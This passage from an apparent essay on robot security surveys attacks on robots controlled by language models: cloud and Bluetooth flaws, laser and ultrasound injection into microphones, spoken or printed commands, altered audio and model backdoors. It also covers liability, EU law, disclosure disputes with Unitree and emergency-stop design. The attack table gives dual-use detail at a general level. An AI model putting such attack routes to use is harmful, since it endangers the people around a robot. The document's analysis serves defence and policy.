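Unitree could stop the demonstrated UniBLEed attack by changing its cloud service, but blocking light or ultrasound from a microphone may require new parts, which are expensive to install once the robots are in people's homes. Attacks that use ordinary speech are even harder to prevent, because a robot that guides visitors through a station has to listen to strangers.

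VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* also states that attacks on perception need "no firmware modification and no network breach". It supports this with research on robots controlled by language models, which shows more about whether such attacks are possible than how often they will happen. VicOne also sells the kind of protection it recommends.

The risk could depend heavily on how many strangers a robot meets. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would try to trick a robot by speaking to it. A household robot that meets five new visitors a week would face an attempt about once every 38 years, while a robot in a station where 2,000 new people pass it each day would face one every five days. Most attempts might fail or be harmless, but a robot that accepts orders from any voice would give pranksters many chances to find a trick that works.

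Sensor attacks may also leave less evidence than network break-ins, which can show up in connection records or altered files. But operators can miss network break-ins too, and one of the Vision 60 flaws let an intruder join a live session without the operator noticing.

Being able to patch software also helps less in practice than in principle. Half of the robot records in the database lack a confirmed fix, and owners don't always install the fixes that exist. If nobody updates a robot, an attack on a Bluetooth flaw can still work after a patch is released, just as a sensor attack may.

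### What each route demands of an attacker

The table compares the attack routes using the evidence so far. The distances for sound and light come from tests on phones, speakers and small devices, so they are only a rough guide for robots.

| Route | Distance | Equipment | Knowledge | Robots reached | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud flaw | Anywhere online | Computer | High to find, often low to reuse | Up to thousands | Spying or remote control |
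| Bluetooth or Wi-Fi flaw | Usually radio range | Computer or phone | High to find, often low to reuse | One, or more if it spreads | Full control |
| Plain speech or a sign | Earshot or camera view | Voice or printed page | Low, but higher for optimised signs | One, or each robot that passes | Failure or the attacker's choice of task |
| Ultrasound or laser at a microphone | Centimetres to several metres for ultrasound, up to 110 metres for a laser | Specialised | The device and the commands it accepts | Usually one | A false command |
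| Sound at a motion sensor | Contact to about 8 metres | Speaker | The sensor's resonance | Usually one | Failure or a fall, with crude steering at best |
| Altered audio | Earshot, or none for a shared file | Speaker or file | Usually the model's internals | One, or many through a shared file | A missing or wrong transcript, sometimes a chosen command |
| Backdoor | Any distance to plant, near the robot to trigger | Access to the model or its training data | High to plant, low to trigger | Every robot with that model | Failure or the attacker's chosen action |

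An attacker's method probably also depends on their motive. A spy wants lasting access to a robot and its cameras, which a cloud or Bluetooth flaw can provide. A teenager who wants to make a delivery robot do something silly is more likely to shout at it or hold up a sign than to aim a laser at its microphone. Ordinary words, spoken or written, are therefore the most plausible sensor attack in the near future.

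If manufacturers close the easy wireless routes into a robot, someone standing beside it could have more reason to attack through its microphone or camera. For robots already in use, it makes sense to fix wireless and cloud flaws first, because a single fix can protect thousands of machines. Designers of a new robot can't put off securing its sensors in the same way, because they have to choose its microphones and build an independent stop before they sell it.

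## Who is responsible, and what should researchers publish?

A company that builds a robot with an unprotected microphone may have to answer for that choice when somebody gets hurt. Suppose a care home has a robot that moves furniture on spoken orders. A visitor stands up to pour tea. Somebody in the car park points a laser at the robot's microphone and injects the words "take the chair away". The robot pulls the chair back just as the visitor sits down, and she breaks her wrist. The robot's log contains an ordinary order that any nurse could have given.

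The case is invented, but Sugawara and colleagues did send a command by laser over 75 metres and through double glazing. The words are dangerous only when somebody is about to sit on the chair.

### Who could have prevented the injury?

It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have foreseen and prevented. The table shows what this means for everyone involved except the visitor, who may not have known that the robot took spoken orders.

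| Party | Could foresee | Could have done | More to blame if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That the robot would obey, though perhaps not that anyone would fall | Left the robot alone | They could see the visitor |
| Robot maker | Signal injection, from research published since 2017 | Compared the microphones, kept chairs still near people | Somebody had reported this weakness to it |
| Model supplier | That customers would put the model in robots | Little, since the model understood the words correctly | It had claimed that the model could recognise false orders |
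| Installer | That outsiders had a clear view through the window | Registered the staff's voices, removed skills the home didn't need | It switched off a safeguard to save time |
| Care home | What the maker and installer had explained | Followed the instructions, installed updates | It ignored a warning |

The model supplier would bear much more responsibility if the cause had been a backdoor in its model. The care home's responsibility depends on its having staff and training as an organisation, because a private owner can hardly be expected to know that a microphone responds to light.

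Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. A burglar is fully to blame for a theft, but a locksmith who knowingly sold a lock that opens with a paper clip has also done wrong, and the burglar's guilt doesn't reduce the locksmith's.

Nor does foreseeing an attack oblige a maker to prevent it at any price. American negligence law has a rough test for this, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

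B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that it costs €20,000 to make a fleet of robots compare their microphones, and that an injury like the visitor's costs €300,000. If there is a 10% chance of one such injury in the fleet's lifetime, P × L is €30,000 and the maker should add the check. At 5% it is €15,000, and the maker could reasonably leave it out.

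Nobody knows P for laser attacks on robots, so a maker could argue for almost any answer. A rule that the robot must not move a chair while someone is within reach of it is easier to justify, because it would also prevent injuries from misheard or careless orders. Those probably happen far more often than attacks, so P is larger, and the maker can estimate it from ordinary accidents.

Dividing the blame also takes evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. If the care robot kept only a transcript, nobody could tell the injected order from a nurse's. Recordings from all its microphones would show that only one had picked up the voice, but the robot would then be recording conversations in residents' bedrooms. A compromise would be to hold the last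 minute of sound in temporary memory and save it only when the robot detects an impact or someone presses the stop button.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have alternatives. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

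Matthias then imagines a robot pet that can change its way of walking. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, and while galloping it runs into a small child. The maker didn't program it to gallop and couldn't have predicted that it would. The parents only switched it on. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either, since neither had enough control, and that the usual ways of assigning responsibility leave a gap. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If neither the programmers nor the commanding officer can fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon does, only the weapon is left to blame, and punishing a machine is pointless.

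In the care home, the attacker did have control in Matthias's sense, because they knew what they were doing, chose to do it and could have done otherwise. The maker couldn't predict that this chair would move at this moment, but it could know that robots with such microphones accept false orders. We blame somebody who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground, even though they can't predict which child it will bite. Matthias concedes something close to this in a footnote about a self-adjusting lift, whose maker might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He sets that aside as a different point, but it is the main one for attacks that researchers have already described.

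His examples also rely on machines that keep learning after they are sold. Most of the attack experiments used models that had finished training and no longer changed, so a maker could have tested exactly the model that the attacker faced. His other reason, that nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, applies better to these models. Makers can only test how a network behaves, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor.

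A gap in responsibility might therefore remain in two kinds of case. In the first, someone intending a harmless prank uses an attack so new that no competent maker would have thought of it. In the second, there is no attacker, as when a robot responds to a character in a television play saying "take the chair away". Even then, the maker may be at fault for letting the robot take commands from a television.

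An attacker whom the police never find is a different problem, because somebody is to blame even if nobody knows who. In either case, an injured visitor still has medical bills. Matthias notes that societies sometimes use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay without proof that it was careless, so the injured person may be compensated even when nobody can be blamed.

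### What European law requires

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the most useful law for the visitor. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. She would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was negligent. The attacker's part in the injury doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The manufacturer can generally escape liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence is hard to use if the attack had already been described in published research.

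It makes no difference in principle whether an attack came through the network or the microphone. The visitor's lawyer would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a care robot to resist lasers. A court might decide that this is too much to expect, but still find a robot defective if it pulls a chair from under somebody.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers the robot's design and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The wording doesn't mention networks or software, so it plausibly covers attacks that use a false voice, a laser or a sound that shakes a gyroscope. But this requirement applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a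 manufacturer could argue that an attack by laser from the car park was too unlikely to design against.

Another requirement, on "protection against corruption", suits software intrusion better than false orders. The maker must protect critical software and data, and the machine must collect evidence when anybody alters its software. A false order leaves the software unaltered, so the robot would have nothing to record under this rule. A third requirement says that external radiation must not interfere with the machine's operation. That seems to cover laser light and radio interference, whether or not anyone meant harm, but probably not ultrasound.

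A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. This rule wouldn't have helped the visitor, because moving chairs was part of the robot's job. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions made by software-based safety systems, and to keep those records for a year. But the records are for national authorities checking compliance, not for injured people. It is unclear whether a model that stops learning before it is sold counts as self-evolving.

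Many of the machines in the attack experiments fall outside the regulation. It excludes aircraft, most road vehicles and machines specially designed for military or police use. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Lawmakers probably didn't consider whether a humanoid robot that cooks would count as a household appliance.

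An installer can also legally become the manufacturer by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer didn't plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires new protective measures. Connecting a care robot to a more capable planner might qualify if the robot then needed extra guards.

Article 15 of the AI Act is the only one of these rules clearly written to address adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. An altered song is exactly that kind of input. An ultrasonic order that the speech recogniser transcribes correctly fits better under the general duty to resist outsiders, because the model hasn't made a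 mistake about the words.

However, Article 15 won't apply directly to robots that count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, takes machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk duties start on that same date for AI in other regulated products, and on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, expects that machinery makers will in principle avoid a separate assessment under the AI Act.

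The new requirements will cover only robots whose AI is high-risk. AI is generally high-risk if it protects people's safety or could endanger it by failing, and if the product also needs an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only offers convenience or assistance, unless its failure would endanger people. A planner that can pull a chair away from someone would probably not qualify for this exclusion. But it may still fall outside the high-risk category if the robot's maker is allowed to do the assessment.

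The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including fixing weaknesses during a support period, normally at least five years, and giving researchers an address for reporting them. The act clearly covers a Bluetooth flaw. Its duty to protect data and commands from manipulation could extend to attacks that use a fake voice, though the act deals mainly with digital connections.

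| Law | Applies from | Software intrusion | False sensor signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, if the weakness is a defect | Yes, on the same condition |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Yes | Probably, if the attack was foreseeable |
| AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, but not directly for machinery | Yes | Yes, most clearly for altered sounds and images |
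| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most duties | Yes | Possibly |

Until the new AI requirements arrive, a robot maker has to judge for itself which attacks are foreseeable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to follow current technical standards in their risk assessments when there is no harmonised standard, and to consider the state of science and technology as well if they want to avoid liability. A paper that describes an attack can therefore increase a maker's legal responsibility, even if the maker never read it.

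### What the disputes with Unitree show about publication

Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the manufacturer first and publish later. This gives the manufacturer time to fix the problem and, because publication is coming, a reason to hurry. Researchers have reported weaknesses to Unitree this way several times, with very different results.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the flaws they named UniPwn, began contacting Unitree, the robots' maker, on 14 May 2025. According to BeyondMachines, a security website, they tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses. There was early talk of a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, but Unitree set up an email address for security reports only after two weeks of discussion. IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped answering in July. On 20 September, 129 days after first contacting Unitree, the researchers published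 their findings while the flaws were still in the robots' software. Unitree then said publicly that it had begun work on the problems immediately.

Makris had already had a bad experience with Unitree over an earlier robot dog, and he questioned whether the company was careless or was leaving such flaws in on purpose. He said that he and Finisterre had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire about the force's Go2 before going public, but that the police ignored them too.

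Olivier Laflamme had a much better experience in 2026 with UniBLEed. Unitree fixed the fault in its cloud service within about two months of his report and paid him on 6 August, three weeks before he published. Paganini writes that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal, and gives the bounty as $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700. Spread over his three months of work, either figure comes to roughly $2,000 a month, which is a token payment for someone with his skills.

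Even this disclosure came before the repair to the robot's own software, reportedly by five days, but the cloud fix had already reduced the risk to owners.

A third case came between these two. On 28 February 2026, the research group AHA! published *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), about a weakness in how Unitree protects its software updates, under its standard disclosure policy. The US National Vulnerability Database records that the weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree was then selling, and that a robot would accept a tampered update. This weakens the argument that a flaw is harmless once the maker can send out an update.

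Unitree's embarrassment in 2025 may explain why it cooperated in 2026, but the company may have had other reasons, such as new customers or coming legislation. The UniPwn case shows more clearly that private reports alone didn't get the flaws fixed in four months. It doesn't show that the researchers had to publish the technical details. A public warning to switch off Bluetooth, with no details, might have embarrassed the company just as much, though Unitree could have denied it more easily.

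### When there is no patch to wait for

Besides putting pressure on one company, publication lets other makers avoid the same mistake, buyers ask better questions, and researchers check whether a defence works. But a published description also helps attackers, especially when it comes with a tool that anyone can run. The UniPwn researchers partly addressed this concern by publishing a demonstration that only restarted the robot, though a skilled reader could probably have adapted it.

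A disclosure deadline gives a software maker time to write an update. It is less useful when the flaw is a microphone that responds to light, because the robots already in people's homes will still have the same microphones when the deadline passes. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix before publishing, they might have to wait until all of those robots were out of use.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 vulnerable robots are in use, each robot lasts five years, and makers sell 20,000 a year. The existing robots have 2.5 years left on average, or 250,000 robot-years in total. If silence delays a safer design by two years, makers sell another 40,000 vulnerable robots, which adds 200,000 robot-years. Let a be the yearly rate of attacks per vulnerable robot if researchers stay silent, and b the rate if they publish. Publication then leads to fewer attacks if

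(b − a) × 250,000 < a × 200,000

which means that b must be less than 1.8 times a. If publication raises the attack rate by half, it is worth it, and if it triples the rate, it isn't. The numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that makers act on what they read. If they ignore the warning, publication only helps the attackers.

Designing a safer robot and attacking an existing one require different information. Engineers need to know the physical principle, the kind of part affected, how strong the effect is and what reduces it. Someone who wants to attack a particular robot right away needs the exact settings for that model or a finished sound file. Researchers can therefore publish what engineers need and give the settings and sound files only to the robot's maker and the component's maker, which may supply the same part to other companies.

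If researchers withhold an attack's settings, others can't fully check the result. Such checks matter because some published defences have failed as soon as somebody attacked them properly. Researchers could share the settings with other groups on request, but they would then have to decide whom to trust. Withholding the settings also achieves little if the attack is easy to rediscover. There is hardly anything to withhold about an attack that uses plain speech or a printed sign, because people can easily guess that a robot that reads notes might obey one.

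### Who may give the robot orders?

Checking who is speaking would have made the attack on the care home harder, but it could also lock out the residents. An unusual voice needn't be a problem for such a check if it stays consistent, but some conditions change a person's speech from one hour to the next. Developers may also have trained the check on few voices like the residents', and the speech recogniser still has to understand the words.

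An average can hide this. Suppose that a check wrongly rejects 2% of orders from most users but 30% from people whose speech is slurred after a stroke, and that one user in 20 belongs to the second group. The average is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

which looks acceptable in a brochure. In a care home, where half the users might have such speech, the average would be 16%. A maker should therefore publish separate error rates for the people most likely to need the robot.

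Making the check more lenient for those users would let them give orders, but it would also make them easier to impersonate, so the people who depend most on the robot would get the weakest protection. It seems fairer to offer everybody a second way of giving orders, such as a button or a tablet, and to require a second confirmation for risky actions whoever is speaking. Some residents can't use a tablet either and may need a carer to confirm for them, which takes away some of the independence the robot was supposed to give.

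### Anyone may stop it

A visitor needs a different kind of access, the ability to stop the robot. She has no account on it and never agreed to share a room with it, but it can hurt her as easily as it can hurt its owner. This is another reason for the rule suggested earlier for voice checks, that anyone may stop the robot but only a few people may command it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation already treats stop controls differently from other controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. Stopping takes priority over starting, the emergency stop must work at all times, and the designer may restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. Its drafters had control panels in mind, but the same division would work for a robot that takes spoken commands.

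Strangers can abuse the rule. If 2,000 people a day pass a robot in a station and one in 500 stops it for fun, that makes four stops a day. If staff need ten minutes to restart it each time, the robot loses 40 minutes a day. Under the regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the robot, only allow someone to restart it. A designer could instead make a stranger's shouted "stop" pause the robot until the space around it is clear, and keep the lasting stop for the physical button.

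Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. If it is lifting a resident out of bed and somebody shouts "stop", cutting the power could drop her. Freezing might leave her hanging in an awkward position, and lowering her would be wrong if her arm is caught underneath. The regulation allows for some of this. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements first, and a machine doesn't need one if it wouldn't reduce the danger. "Stop" should therefore mean going to the safest state the robot can reach, which its designer has to work out for each task.

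The person who shouts won't know what that state is. If the robot keeps moving after "stop" because it is lowering the resident, a frightened visitor may think it has ignored her and may grab its arm. The Machinery Regulation requires some learning machines to tell their operators what they are about to do and why, where relevant. The visitor isn't an operator, but she needs the explanation at least as much at that moment.
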